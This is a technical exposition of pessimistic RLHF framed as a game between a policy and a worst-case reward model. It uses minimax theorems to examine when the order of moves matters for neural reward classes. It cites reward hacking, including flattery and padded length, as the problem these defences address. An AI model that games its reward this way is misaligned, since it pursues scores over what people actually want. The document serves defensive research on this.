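# When max-min and min-max differ for neural reward models

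## What game do a policy and a worst-case reward model play?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and developers fit a second network, the reward model, to predict which response people prefer. They then adjust the language model so that its responses score highly under the reward model. The language model is called the policy, which is a rule that gives a probability to each response to a prompt.

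The second stage is prone to reward hacking, in which the policy drifts toward responses that score well but that people would not like. One proposed defence replaces the single fitted reward model with a set of models, all consistent with the comparisons, and trains the policy against whichever model scores it lowest. Training then becomes a game between a policy and a reward model. The outcome can depend on which moves first, and the theorems that guarantee the order doesn't matter require convexity conditions that sets of neural networks generally don't satisfy.

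### From comparisons to a reward

Write x for a prompt, y for a response and r(x, y) for the score that a reward model gives the pair. Scores and human choices meet in the Bradley-Terry model, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, treats as the source of the canonical reward model. The chance that a person prefers response y₁ to response y₀ depends on the difference of their scores:

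P(y₁ beats y₀ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₀)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores mean a coin flip. A lead of one point means a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of three points about 95%. Given N comparisons, with wᵢ the winner and lᵢ the loser of the i-th, the log-likelihood of a reward model is

ℓ(r) = Σᵢ log σ(r(xᵢ, wᵢ) − r(xᵢ, lᵢ)).

The usual practice is to pick the network with the highest ℓ. The data loss L(r) = −ℓ(r)/N is ℓ negated and averaged.

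Only differences enter the formula. Adding five points to every response to some prompt leaves ℓ exactly where it was, so no amount of data settles the overall level of the scores. That is harmless while a policy maximises one fixed reward, because the shift raises every policy equally. It matters once an adversary picks the reward. The adversary could lower all scores together at no cost in likelihood, and every policy would sink to whatever floor the class of networks allows. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore subtract the expected reward of a fixed reference distribution. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, do the same with what they call a baseline policy, and in their experiments they use the preferred responses in the dataset. The value of a policy π under a reward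 r is then

V(π, r) = (expected r when π writes the response) − (expected r when the baseline writes it),

and a uniform shift cancels here just as it does in the likelihood.

Reward hacking comes from responses that the comparisons do not cover. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with one prompt and three possible responses, a, b and c, whose true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. The dataset contains a single comparison, in which a beat b. Direct preference optimization (DPO) fits the policy to comparisons without training a separate reward model. Any policy that never produces b minimizes the DPO loss, however it divides its probability between a and c. A policy that answers c half the time can therefore minimize the loss, although c is the worst response.

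The same thing happens with an explicit reward model. Suppose scores must lie between 0 and 1. The best fit scores a at 1 and b at 0, while c's score depends on how the network extrapolates. If that score is 1, maximising the fitted reward does not favour a over c. At realistic scale, the symptom is that the trained reward model's score diverges, as optimisation proceeds, from the score of a stronger "gold" model that stands in for human judgement. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) describes this divergence and lists flattery of the user and padded length among the habits of hacked policies.

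### The rewards that the data allow

Let F be the class of reward functions that a given network architecture can express. Zhan and colleagues keep every member of F that explains the comparisons nearly as well as the best one:

R = { r in F : ℓ(r) ≥ (highest ℓ in F) − ζ }.

A larger slack ζ gives a larger set R, which is called a confidence set or version space. The slack is chosen based on the complexity of F so that, if F contains the true reward r*, R also contains it with high probability. In the example, the best attainable log-likelihood is log σ(1), about −0.31. A slack of 0.2 admits every reward that puts a at least 0.40 above b, including the true reward, where the lead is 0.5. The score of c can be anything from 0 to 1.

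A pessimistic learner judges each policy by its lowest value over such a set and picks the policy whose lowest value is highest. *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using ℓp Confidence Sets* (Li, Ma and Srebro, 2022) formulates pessimism this way. If R contains r*, a policy's true value is at least its lowest value over R.

In the three-response example, let response a be the baseline. A policy that answers b with probability p and c with probability q has value −p(r(a) − r(b)) − q(r(a) − r(c)). The worst reward in R scores a at 1 and the others at 0, which makes the value −(p + q). This is highest when p and q are both 0, so the pessimistic policy always answers a. It avoids c because c is bad under some reward in R, whether or not the data show that c is bad.

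Researchers build the set R in several ways. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) assumes a reward that is linear in fixed features and takes a region around the maximum-likelihood weights. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) trains an ensemble and uses the lowest of its reward estimates for each response separately. This second adversary is stronger than one confined to R because it can use a different ensemble member for each response, while the confined adversary must apply one reward function to every response. The rest of the analysis concerns the confined adversary.

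### Two orders of moves

The pessimistic rule is a max-min problem:

policy-first value = max_π min_{r∈R} V(π, r).

The outer operator belongs to the player who commits first. Here the policy commits, and the worst reward in R is then chosen against that particular policy. Swapping the operators gives the min-max problem:

reward-first value = min_{r∈R} max_π V(π, r).

In the min-max problem, the reward is chosen first, and the policy then maximises that reward. The literature uses these labels loosely. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* uses "min-max objective" for optimising a policy against the worst reward in a region, which is max-min in the order used here, so the label alone doesn't settle which operator is outermost. Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, stress that many machine-learning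 problems have a built-in order. In adversarial training, the developer picks a classifier and the attacker then picks noise to defeat it. Pessimism has the same order, with the policy chosen first and the worst-case reward second.

The policy-first value never exceeds the reward-first value. The proof, in essence the one in the University of Michigan's *Minimax theorems*, takes two lines:

1. For any policy π′ and any reward r′ in R, min_{r∈R} V(π′, r) ≤ V(π′, r′) ≤ max_π V(π, r′).
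2. The left end does not involve r′ and the right end does not involve π′, so the inequality survives maximising the left over π′ and minimising the right over r′.

This is weak duality. It requires no assumptions about V, F or R, and it means that moving second is never a disadvantage. The difference between the reward-first value and the policy-first value is the duality gap.

Matching pennies shows that the gap can be positive. Two players each show a coin, and one of them, the matcher, wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they do not. Endriss (2024), in *Zero-Sum Games*, points out that if players must choose heads or tails, the matcher gets −1 when going first and +1 when going second. If each player may instead commit to a probability of heads, the expected payoff is 0 in either order, because a player who shows heads half the time gets 0 on average whatever the opponent does.

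The game between a policy and a reward model falls between those two cases, because the policy can mix but the adversary must name a single member of R. A policy can mix because it is a probability distribution over responses. Suppose a prompt has two responses, "heads" and "tails", and R contains only two rewards, one scoring heads +1 and tails −1, the other the reverse. The baseline is an even split between the responses, which is worth 0 under both rewards. If the policy commits first, it splits evenly and secures 0. If the adversary commits first, the policy plays the response that the chosen reward favours, and the value is +1. The gap is therefore 1. It would vanish if R also contained the average of the two rewards, which scores both responses 0. Because V is linear in the reward, averaging reward functions does for the adversary what tossing a coin does in matching pennies. The classical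 minimax theorems work by guaranteeing that moves of this kind are available.

When the gap is zero there is normally a saddle point: a policy π̂ and a reward r̂, each a best response to the other. In symbols,

V(π, r̂) ≤ V(π̂, r̂) ≤ V(π̂, r) for every policy π and every r in R.

If a saddle point (π̂, r̂) exists, then the reward-first value ≤ max_π V(π, r̂) = V(π̂, r̂) = min_{r∈R} V(π̂, r) ≤ the policy-first value. Weak duality gives the reverse inequality, so the two values are equal. Conversely, if the two values are equal and both optima are attained, the policy that solves the max-min problem and the reward that solves the min-max problem form a saddle point.

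Without convexity, even a smooth payoff may have no saddle point. Jin and colleagues give the example sin(x + y), where one player picks x to lower the payoff and the other picks y to raise it. Whoever moves second controls the sum, so the value is −1 when x is chosen second and +1 when y is. No saddle point exists even locally, because at every stationary point the function curves the same way in x as in y and so cannot be a minimum in x and a maximum in y. They also note that the problem with a fixed order of moves has a solution whenever the payoff is continuous and the sets of moves are compact. A pessimistic policy can therefore exist even without a saddle point.

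Even when the max-min and min-max values are equal, a developer who solves the reward-first problem and takes any best response to its solution could end up with an unprotected policy. For example, adding the all-zero reward to the heads-and-tails set makes both values 0. Every policy is a best response to the zero reward, including the one that always answers "heads", whose worst value over R is −1. A further term in the objective, standard in RLHF for other reasons, removes such ties.

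### The KL penalty and the best response

In practice, developers train the policy π to maximise reward minus β times its Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from a fixed reference policy π_ref, usually the language model as it stood before this stage. The divergence is the average, over responses drawn from π, of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they differ more. The reference policy may or may not be the same as the baseline policy in the earlier formula, which only sets the zero of the reward scale.

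With the charge included in V, the best response to a given reward has a closed form. For each prompt define

Z_r(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) e^(r(x, y)/β) and π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z_r(x).

So π_r takes the reference probabilities, multiplies each by the exponential of reward over β, and rescales them to sum to one. Substituting this definition into the objective gives, for any policy π,

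expected reward − β KL(π, π_ref) = β log Z_r(x) − β KL(π, π_r).

The term β log Z_r(x) does not depend on π. The last step, as *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) sets it out, is Gibbs' inequality: a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions are identical. The maximum is therefore at π = π_r and nowhere else, which settles the problem of ties. The highest value that any policy can reach under r is

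V*(r) = (average over prompts of β log Z_r(x)) − (expected r under the baseline).

The first part is a log-sum-exp, a smoothed maximum. It approaches the highest score among responses the reference policy can produce as β shrinks, and the reference policy's average score as β grows.

This formula makes the reward-first problem attractive because it gives the inner maximum, leaving only the minimisation of V*(r) over rewards r in R. The policy-first problem has no comparable shortcut when R is a set of networks, since each change of policy requires a new search for the worst network.

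The penalty does not prevent reward hacking by itself. In the three-response example, Liu and colleagues give the reference policy probabilities 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10 for a, b and c. If β = 0.5 and the fitted reward is 1, 0 and 1, the formula for π_r raises the probability of c from 0.10 to 0.16. Under the worst-case reward of 1, 0 and 0, it falls to 0.03. A smaller β raises the 0.16 further, up to a limit of 0.18. The penalty controls how far the policy moves in the direction set by the reward. In this small example, the reward 1, 0, 0 is the worst one against every policy, so it forms a saddle point with its best response and the order of moves doesn't matter. With richer sets of rewards, the worst reward usually changes with the policy, as it did for heads and tails.

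### A limit on the adversary, or a price

So far the adversary has obeyed a limit: any reward in R is free, and any reward outside it is forbidden. Zhan and colleagues call the resulting optimisation computationally hard in general, and for practical use they move the limit into the objective with a Lagrange multiplier. The problem becomes

max_π min_{r∈F} [ V(π, r) + λ L(r) ].

The adversary may now pick any reward in F, but λ times the data loss is added to the objective it minimises. Liu and colleagues start from this penalised form, but they include the KL penalty and put the weight on the value term instead of the loss. In the three-response example, the adversary can lower the score of c to 0 without raising the loss, because no comparison involves c. Scoring b level with a would raise the loss from 0.31 to 0.69, so the adversary would do it only if it lowered the policy's value by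 more than 0.38λ.

Hahami and colleagues penalize a different adversary, one that acts on each response separately. They start from a believed distribution over a response's reward, such as the spread of an ensemble, and let the adversary replace it with another distribution, subject to a penalty of β times the KL divergence between the two. The response's effective reward is then −β log E[e^(−r/β)], with the expectation taken over the believed distribution. This is close to the ensemble's mean when β is large and approaches its minimum as β falls toward zero. In their illustration, eight of ten reward models give a suspect response a high score and two give it a low one, and lowering β shifts weight onto those two.

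Penalising the adversary's loss with a weight λ is not equivalent to setting a limit on that loss. For a fixed policy, let r̂ be the reward model the adversary chooses at weight λ. Then r̂ is also the worst reward model among those whose loss is at most L(r̂), so every λ corresponds to some limit. That limit depends on the policy, so a single λ corresponds to different version spaces for different policies. Conversely, when F is not convex, some limits may not correspond to any λ. Liu and colleagues remark that Zhan and colleagues gave no statistical guarantee for the penalised version, and they prove one for their own. Weak duality holds for both versions because its proof does not depend on the form of the payoff. In the penalised game, however, a policy's worst-case score is a lower bound on its true value only after subtracting λL(r*).

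## When does the order of moves make no difference?

In the heads-and-tails game, adding the average of the two rewards to R closed the gap. Minimax theorems generalise this by giving conditions on the players' moves and the payoff under which the policy-first and reward-first values are equal. Convexity, or some substitute for it, lets each player average moves. Compactness and semicontinuity stop the payoff from jumping at a limit. The reward game meets nearly all of these conditions.

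### Three theorems

Von Neumann (1928), in *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele*, proved the first theorem of this kind. In its best-known form, each player has a finite list of moves, and A_ij is the payoff when the maximiser plays move i and the minimiser plays move j. If the players may choose probabilities p and q over their moves, then

max_p min_q Σ p_i A_ij q_j = min_q max_p Σ p_i A_ij q_j.

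Matching pennies is the case where each player has two moves. Frenk, Kassay and Kolumbán (2002) point out in *Equivalent Results in Minimax Theory* that von Neumann's 1928 paper also covered any continuous payoff on the two players' sets of probabilities, provided the payoff is quasi-concave for the maximiser and quasi-convex for the minimiser. They suspect that later authors forgot this general version because von Neumann's book with Oskar Morgenstern contains only the version for payoff tables.

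A set is convex if it contains the whole segment between any two of its members. A payoff V(π, r) is quasi-convex in r if, for every policy π and number c, the rewards with V(π, r) ≤ c form a convex set. It is quasi-concave in π if, for every reward r and number c, the policies with V(π, r) ≥ c form a convex set. Every convex function is quasi-convex, but some quasi-convex functions, such as √|x|, are not convex. In *On von Neumann's Minimax Theorem*, Nikaidô (1954) proved that max-min equals min-max for payoffs that are quasi-concave in π and quasi-convex in r. The proof used a fixed-point argument that required the payoff to be continuous in each variable.

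Sion (1958), in *On General Minimax Theorems*, weakened continuity to semicontinuity. Write Π for the set of policies. In the notation of the reward game, Sion's theorem has these hypotheses:

- Π and R are convex, and at least one of them is compact.
- For each r, V is quasi-concave and upper semicontinuous in π.
- For each π, V is quasi-convex and lower semicontinuous in r.

The conclusion is sup_π inf_r V(π, r) = inf_r sup_π V(π, r), with sup and inf in place of max and min because a player without a compact set may have no best move. In finite dimensions, compact means closed and bounded. Lower semicontinuity in r means that when a sequence of rewards converges, the payoff at the limit is no higher than the value the payoffs approach. An adversary who can get arbitrarily close to a low payoff along such a sequence can therefore reach it. Upper semicontinuity in π means that when a sequence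 of policies converges, the payoff at the limit is no lower than the value the payoffs approach.

Sion gives an example in which max-min and min-max differ because semicontinuity fails at one point. The maximiser picks μ and the minimiser picks ν, both from 0 to 1. The payoff is 0 if μ < 1/2 and ν = 0, or if μ ≥ 1/2 and ν = 1. Otherwise it is 1. If the minimiser moves second, it can always choose the endpoint that gives 0, so max-min is 0. If the minimiser moves first, the maximiser can always find a μ that gives 1, so min-max is 1. Semicontinuity in μ fails at ν = 1, because the values of μ that earn 1 run up to 1/2 without including it. All the other hypotheses hold.

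Ky Fan dispensed with line segments altogether. Fan's *Minimax Theorems*, a 1952 report that appeared in print the next year, requires R to be compact and V to be lower semicontinuous in r, but Π can be any set whatever. In place of convexity in r, Fan uses a condition that later authors call convex-like:

for any r₁ and r₂ in R and any t between 0 and 1, some r₃ in R satisfies V(π, r₃) ≤ t V(π, r₁) + (1 − t) V(π, r₂) for every π.

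The payoff must also be concave-like in π, which is the same condition with the inequality reversed and the players exchanged. Then min_r sup_π V = sup_π min_r V. The reward r₃ must be at least as good for the adversary as a coin toss between r₁ and r₂, against every policy at once, but it need not be their average. Frenk and colleagues explain this in game-theoretic terms. For every random mixture of moves a player might use, there is a single move that dominates it, though the move may differ from one mixture to another. Convex-like and quasi-convex are independent conditions, as Sion notes, so neither theorem is a special case of the other.

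Fan also gives an exact test for when both sets are compact and the payoff is semicontinuous on both sides. The two values are equal if and only if, for any finite lists of rewards r₁, …, r_n and policies π₁, …, π_m, one reward r₀ and one policy π₀ satisfy V(π_k, r₀) ≤ V(π₀, r_i) for every i and k. The original heads-and-tails game fails this test. If the lists contain its two rewards and the policies "always heads" and "always tails", then one listed policy earns +1 under whichever reward serves as r₀, while one listed reward gives 0 or less to whichever policy serves as π₀, so the inequality fails for that policy and reward.

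### Where the proof uses convexity

Borwein and Zhuang, in *On Fan's minimax theorem*, gave a brief proof by separation, the principle that a flat surface can be placed between two disjoint convex sets. The following sketch takes the same route. Suppose that the theorem is false, so that some number c lies strictly between the two values:

policy-first value < c < reward-first value.

1. Since the reward-first value exceeds c, every reward in R has some policy that earns more than c under it. For each policy, lower semicontinuity makes the set of rewards under which it earns more than c an open set. These open sets cover R, so by compactness finitely many of them do. Hence there is a finite list π₁, …, π_m such that every reward in R gives more than c to at least one policy on the list.
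2. Represent each reward r by the point (V(π₁, r), …, V(π_m, r)) in m-dimensional space. Let A be the set of these points together with everything above them in all coordinates. Let Q be the set of points whose coordinates are all at most c. By step 1, A and Q do not meet. If V is convex-like in r, then A is convex, because any average of two rewards' points lies on or above the point of some third reward. Q is convex too. A plane therefore separates them, and its direction supplies weights w₁, …, w_m, none negative and summing to one, with Σ w_k V(π_k, r) ≥ c for every r in R.
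3. Let π̄ be the policy that follows π_k with probability w_k. If V is concave in π, then V(π̄, r) ≥ Σ w_k V(π_k, r) ≥ c for every r. So π̄ secures at least c against every reward, which contradicts the assumption that the policy-first value is below c.

Step 2 uses the convexity of the adversary's set, and step 3 uses the convexity of the policy's. In the heads-and-tails game with only the two original rewards, the argument fails at step 2. If c = 1/2 and the listed policies are "always heads" and "always tails", the rewards become the points (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Neither point is in Q, but their midpoint (0, 0) is, so no line can have both points on one side and Q on the other.

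Separation also yields results other than Fan's theorem. Frenk and colleagues show that finite-dimensional separation, Fan's theorem, and the results of von Neumann, Ville, Wald, Kneser and others are equivalent by deriving them from one another in a closed chain. Sion needed a covering theorem of Knaster, Kuratowski and Mazurkiewicz instead, because A need not be convex when the payoff is only quasi-convex.

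### Checking the reward game

The policy's side is no obstacle to swapping max and min as long as every stochastic policy is available. For any two policies π₁ and π₂ and any t between 0 and 1, the mixture tπ₁(y|x) + (1 − t)π₂(y|x) is also a policy, so the set of policies is convex. One can sample from the mixture by tossing a weighted coin to decide which of the two policies should answer. Expected reward is linear in these probabilities, and the KL divergence is convex in π because it is a sum of convex terms π log π minus linear terms π log π_ref. Subtracting β times the divergence from the expected reward therefore gives a payoff that is concave in π. The divergence is infinite if a policy produces a response that the reference policy never does, so Liu and colleagues restrict Π to policies without such responses, which still form a convex set.

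For the adversary, V is linear in r apart from the KL term, which does not depend on r. So if R contains all averages of its members, V is convex-like in r, with r₃ equal to the average.

The set R contains the reward functions in F whose log-likelihood is above the threshold. The likelihood requirement preserves convexity, so if F is convex, R is too. Each comparison contributes log σ(z) to the log-likelihood, where z is the winner's reward minus the loser's. The second derivative of log σ(z) is −σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), which is negative, so log σ is concave. Since z is linear in the reward function r, the log-likelihood is a sum of concave functions of r and is therefore concave in r. The functions whose log-likelihood is above any given number then form a convex set. In the three-response example, that set consists of the rewards that put a at least 0.40 above b. Averaging a reward that puts a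 0.40 above b with one that puts a 1 above b gives a difference of 0.70, which also qualifies.

This concavity applies to the reward as a function, with one coordinate for each prompt-response pair. It does not carry over to a network's weights, because scores depend nonlinearly on them. The penalised game meets the same condition because the data loss L(r) is convex in r, so adding λL(r) to a linear payoff leaves the payoff convex.

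Compactness is easy to arrange. The comparisons alone do not bound the scores, so the class F must bound them. A class of networks is compact if the weights are restricted to a closed, bounded range, because the function a network computes varies continuously with its weights. The set of policies is also compact if each prompt has finitely many possible responses. Both theorems need only one of these two sets to be compact.

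The remaining condition is that F is convex. If it is, R is the intersection of two convex sets, so R is convex and the two values are equal. If F is not convex, the theorems don't guarantee equality, but the values may still be equal, as in the three-response example, where one reward was the worst for every policy. Any set with such a member is convex-like, whatever its shape, because that member can always serve as r₃.

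In general, replacing convexity with Fan's weaker condition helps little. Suppose r₃ is to replace the average r̄ of two rewards, and let d = r₃ − r̄. The condition V(π, r₃) ≤ V(π, r̄) must hold for every policy, including one that picks the response with the largest d for each prompt. So the largest d cannot exceed the average of d over the baseline's responses. An average can equal the maximum only if d is constant on all the responses that the baseline can produce. If the baseline can produce every response, r₃ must equal r̄ up to a shift that may vary by prompt and that affects no policy's value. Being convex-like is then effectively equivalent to being convex. The penalised game leaves slightly more room for r₃ to differ from r̄, because averaging two rewards usually lowers the data loss, and r₃ can give up that reduction.

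### Reward classes that pass

The simplest convex class is the set of tables that give every prompt-response pair its own number, chosen independently between fixed bounds. The set is convex because any average of two such tables is also in it. For language, the table would be astronomically large, and we would learn nothing about a third response from comparing two others.

Linear rewards generalise better. Here r(x, y) = θ · φ(x, y), where φ is a fixed list of features and θ ranges over a convex set such as a ball. The average of two such rewards is the linear reward whose weights are the average of the two θs. A developer who freezes a pretrained network and fits only its final linear layer is using such a class. Training the earlier layers changes φ, so the argument no longer applies.

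The class of all functions with a given Lipschitz constant K is also convex. The value of such a function changes by at most K times the distance between two inputs, and by the triangle inequality an average of two such functions obeys the same limit. On a compact domain, the functions in this class that share a fixed bound also form a compact set. Liu and colleagues assume a compact and convex-like reward class in order to swap the order of moves, and they name linear and Lipschitz classes as examples. The Lipschitz example includes every function that obeys the limit, whether or not a particular network can compute it. The networks of one architecture that obey the limit form a much smaller set, and the average of two of them may need a larger network.

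Independent intervals are a special case. Ahmed, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning*, start from an estimated reward r̂(x, y) and let the true score of each response lie anywhere within a radius κ(x, y) of it. Their payoff is the expected reward minus the KL penalty, with no baseline. The adversary's best move is then to set every score to r̂ − κ, whatever the policy. Because one reward is worst against every policy, the order of moves makes no difference, and this holds even for a set of policies that is not convex. The robust policy is

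π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) e^((r̂(x, y) − κ(x, y))/β),

which is the ordinary KL-penalised policy with each response's probability multiplied by e^(−κ/β) and the total rescaled to one. In the three-response example with β = 0.5, a radius of 1 for response c and 0 for the others multiplies c's weight by about 0.14. That accounts for the fall from 0.16 to 0.03 in c's probability. If a baseline is subtracted, the adversary's best move depends on the policy: it lowers the scores of responses that the policy favours more than the baseline does and raises the others. The two values are still equal if all stochastic policies are available, since a set defined by independent intervals is convex.

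Ahmed and colleagues derive the radii from a graph that links responses people have compared, so a response with few comparisons gets a wide interval. They prove that if the graph is connected, an ellipsoid around the estimate contains the true reward with high probability, and they set κ to the ellipsoid's extent in each coordinate. The ellipsoid is convex, so the two values would be equal over it too. The box of intervals contains the ellipsoid, so using the box can lower the policy-first value but cannot raise it. In their gridworld test, the robust policy earned a return of 0.609, against 0.570 for DPO. The language-model test is weaker evidence. They reweighted outputs by an ambiguity score, and preference accuracy stayed at 0.58, with a confidence interval that includes 0.5.

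### Policies that cannot mix

Step 3 of the proof needs a policy at least as good as a coin toss between the policies on its list. The set of all stochastic policies contains one, but the set that a particular network can express may not. Greedy decoding, which always outputs the most probable continuation, is an extreme case. The heads-and-tails reward set becomes convex if we enlarge it so that heads scores s and tails scores −s for any s from −1 to 1. A policy that must always answer "heads" or always answer "tails" earns −1 if it commits first. If the adversary commits first, its best choice is s = 0 and the policy earns 0, so the gap is 1 even though the reward set is convex.

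Best-of-n sampling causes a milder version of the problem. The system draws n responses from the reference policy and returns the one that a scoring function ranks highest. Suppose the reference policy is an even split, n is 2, and ties go to heads. Then only two policies are possible, one that answers "heads" three quarters of the time and one that does so a quarter of the time. With the same convex set of rewards, either policy guarantees only −1/2 when the policy is chosen first. The value is still 0 when the reward is chosen first, so the gap is 1/2. Choosing between the two scoring functions by a coin toss for each prompt would close the gap.

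Sampling a language model's responses at random does not make the set of policies convex. Suppose one model always writes "heads heads" and another always writes "tails tails". An even mixture of the two never writes "heads tails", but a model that averages their probabilities at each position writes it a quarter of the time. To reproduce the mixture, a single network would have to weight the two models' next-token probabilities by how likely each model was to have produced the text so far. A fixed architecture may lack the capacity for this when both models are large. The developer can instead choose between the two networks at random for each prompt, but must then store both.

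### A theorem for overparameterised policy networks

A policy's value is generally not concave in its network's weights, so the classical theorems do not apply directly to a game in which the maximiser chooses weights. Zeng, Doan and Romberg (2023), in *Connected Superlevel Set in (Deep) Reinforcement Learning and its Application to Minimax Theorems*, replace concavity with a condition on paths. A family of payoffs f(·, r), one for each reward r, is equiconnected if any two points x₁ and x₂ in the maximiser's set have a continuous path p between them with

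f(p(α), r) ≥ min{ f(x₁, r), f(x₂, r) } for every α between 0 and 1 and every r.

The payoff along the path never falls below its lower endpoint value, and the same path must meet this condition for every reward. Quasi-concavity is the case in which the path is a straight line. Zeng and colleagues adapt a minimax theorem by Stephen Simons to show that max-min and min-max are equal if f is continuous in each variable, equiconnected on the maximiser's side and convex in r, and the minimiser's set is convex and compact. Other mathematicians had also replaced convexity with connectedness. For instance, *Two-Function Topological Minimax Theorems* (Kindler, 1998) generalises three theorems of this type.

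Their setting is a Markov decision process, in which an agent moves among finitely many states, chooses an action in each and collects a reward. The agent's value J_r(π) is its long-run average reward. They assume that the process is ergodic, meaning that under every policy the agent keeps returning to every state without a fixed rhythm. Let μ₁(s) and μ₂(s) be the fractions of time that policies π₁ and π₂ spend in state s. The path between the two policies is

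π_α(a|s) = [α μ₁(s) π₁(a|s) + (1 − α) μ₂(s) π₂(a|s)] / [α μ₁(s) + (1 − α) μ₂(s)].

Under π_α, the fraction of time spent taking action a in state s is α times the fraction under π₁ plus (1 − α) times the fraction under π₂. Since J_r is linear in these fractions, J_r(π_α) = αJ_r(π₁) + (1 − α)J_r(π₂), which is at least the smaller of J_r(π₁) and J_r(π₂). The formula for π_α does not involve r, so the family is equiconnected.

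For networks, Zeng and colleagues lift this path into the space of weights in four stages:

1. Change each network's weights, without changing its policy, until the outputs of its first layer are linearly independent across states.
2. Move the first network's first layer to match the second's, while the next layer compensates so that the policy stays the same.
3. Bring the layers above the second into agreement as well, with the second layer compensating.
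4. Move only the second layer, so that the policy follows π_α from one endpoint to the other.

Only the last stage changes the policy, so the value under every reward stays constant until then. The construction requires a first layer at least twice as wide as the number of states, layers that narrow steadily toward the output, and an activation function that is strictly monotonic and takes every real value. Leaky ReLU meets the activation requirement, but ordinary ReLU does not because it is flat for negative inputs.

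To apply the theorem to a language model, we can treat each prompt as a state and each whole response as an action, with the next prompt drawn independently of the response. The policy then has no influence on how often each prompt appears, so the path reduces to the plain mixture απ₁ + (1 − α)π₂. The theorem as stated has no KL term, but in this setting the penalised payoff is concave along the same path, so equiconnectedness still holds. The obstacle is the required width, because the output layer has one unit for each possible response and every earlier layer must be wider still. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives 1.25 × 10¹⁴ responses of three tokens. Zeng and colleagues call such networks impractical when there are many states. Treating each token as an action would shrink the output layer, but it would break the ergodicity assumption, because a deterministic policy never reaches most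 partial texts.

Networks this wide can produce any table of strictly positive action probabilities, which allows a shorter proof of the same equality. Each policy can be described by the fraction of time it spends on each state and action. These fractions form a convex set and the payoff is linear in them, so Sion's theorem applies directly. Leaving out policies with zero probabilities does not change either value, because strictly positive policies come arbitrarily close to them. The equality therefore depends on the network's ability to express mixtures, and it is not guaranteed for a smaller network that cannot. Connectedness also does not guarantee that gradient ascent will find the best policy. Zeng and colleagues give the volcano-shaped function −(x² + y²)² + 4(x² + y²) as a counterexample. The points above any given height form a disc or a ring, both connected, yet the gradient is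 zero at the bottom of the crater.

Their theorem still requires a convex reward set, and the application they work out has one. In it, an attacker changes a reward as little as possible, in squared distance, to make a chosen target policy optimal by a fixed margin. The learner sees only the altered reward and guards against every original reward that the attack could have turned into it. Linear inequalities define this set of candidates, so the average of any two candidates is also a candidate. A version space of neural reward models has no comparable description, because membership also depends on whether a network of the given architecture can compute the function.

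## Why are neural reward classes not convex?

The convexity of the network class F is the only hypothesis of the minimax theorems still in doubt. It almost always fails for networks of a fixed size, and a network with one hidden neuron shows why.

### Averaging weights and averaging functions

Suppose a reward model's only input is the length x of a response, where x is −1 for short, 0 for medium and 1 for long. With one hidden neuron, its score is c·ReLU(wx + b) + d, where ReLU(z) is the larger of z and 0, and c, w, b and d are the weights. This class contains ReLU(x), which gives one point to long responses, and ReLU(−x), which gives one point to short ones. The class is not convex because it does not contain their average, |x|/2, which gives half a point to both short and long responses. A one-neuron network's score can rise with length or fall with length, but not both, so computing |x|/2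 takes two neurons.

Averaging two networks' weights can give a different function from averaging their outputs. ReLU(x) has w = 1 and ReLU(−x) has w = −1, and their other weights agree, so the averaged network has w = 0 and scores every response 0. This can happen even when both networks compute the same function. A two-neuron network can compute |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and swapping the two neurons changes the weights but not the function. Averaging the original and swapped weights again gives a network that outputs zero everywhere.

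A policy's value depends only on the scores, so the game needs averages of functions. The theorems can fail if applied to the weights instead, because any two weight vectors have an average but the payoff may not be quasi-convex in the weights. For the networks −ReLU(wx), a policy that splits evenly between short and long responses has value −|w|/2 against a baseline that always gives a medium one. This value is −1/2 at w = 1 and at w = −1 but 0 halfway between them, so the payoff is not quasi-convex in w. Petersen and Zech (2024), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, describe the same trade-off between weights and functions for ordinary training.

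### Nonconvexity for almost every activation

Petersen, Raslan and Voigtlaender (2020) proved in *Topological properties of the set of functions generated by neural networks* that the set of functions computed by feedforward networks with a fixed number of layers and fixed widths is convex only if the activation function is a polynomial. The result assumes that the networks have at least one hidden layer, that the inputs range over a set with non-empty interior, and that the activation is locally Lipschitz, which means that its steepness is bounded on every bounded interval. ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and softplus are all locally Lipschitz and none is a polynomial, so none of them gives a convex class. With a polynomial activation, convexity depends on the width. For one input, one hidden layer of N neurons and the activation x^m, the class is convex exactly when N is at least m.

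The proof works by counting dimensions. A member of F is a centre if the line segment from it to every other member stays inside F, so every member of a convex set is a centre. Let D be the number of weights.

1. Multiplying the output layer by a number multiplies the whole function by that number. F therefore contains every multiple of its members, and the zero function is a centre.
2. Suppose F had D + 1 linearly independent centres. Scaling and averaging would then put every linear combination of them in F, so F would contain a linear space of dimension D + 1.
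3. Now record each network's scores at D + 1 inputs. The D weights determine these D + 1 scores through a locally Lipschitz map, and the image of such a map has zero volume in D + 1 dimensions. So F cannot contain the space in step 2. It has at most D independent centres, and if it is convex it has at most D independent functions.
4. Shifting or stretching a network's input only changes its first-layer weights, so F is closed under both operations. A finite-dimensional family of continuous functions with this property contains only polynomials, which forces the activation to be one.

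F is therefore star-shaped. It contains the segments from a few centres to every member, but a segment between two other members can leave F. Petersen and Zech note that the constant functions are also centres. Neither zero nor the constants help the adversary much. A constant reward is equivalent to the zero reward once we subtract the baseline, and the zero reward gives each comparison even odds, for a loss of 0.69 per comparison. If people's preferences make the data noticeably more predictable than coin flips, enough comparisons will exclude the zero reward from R.

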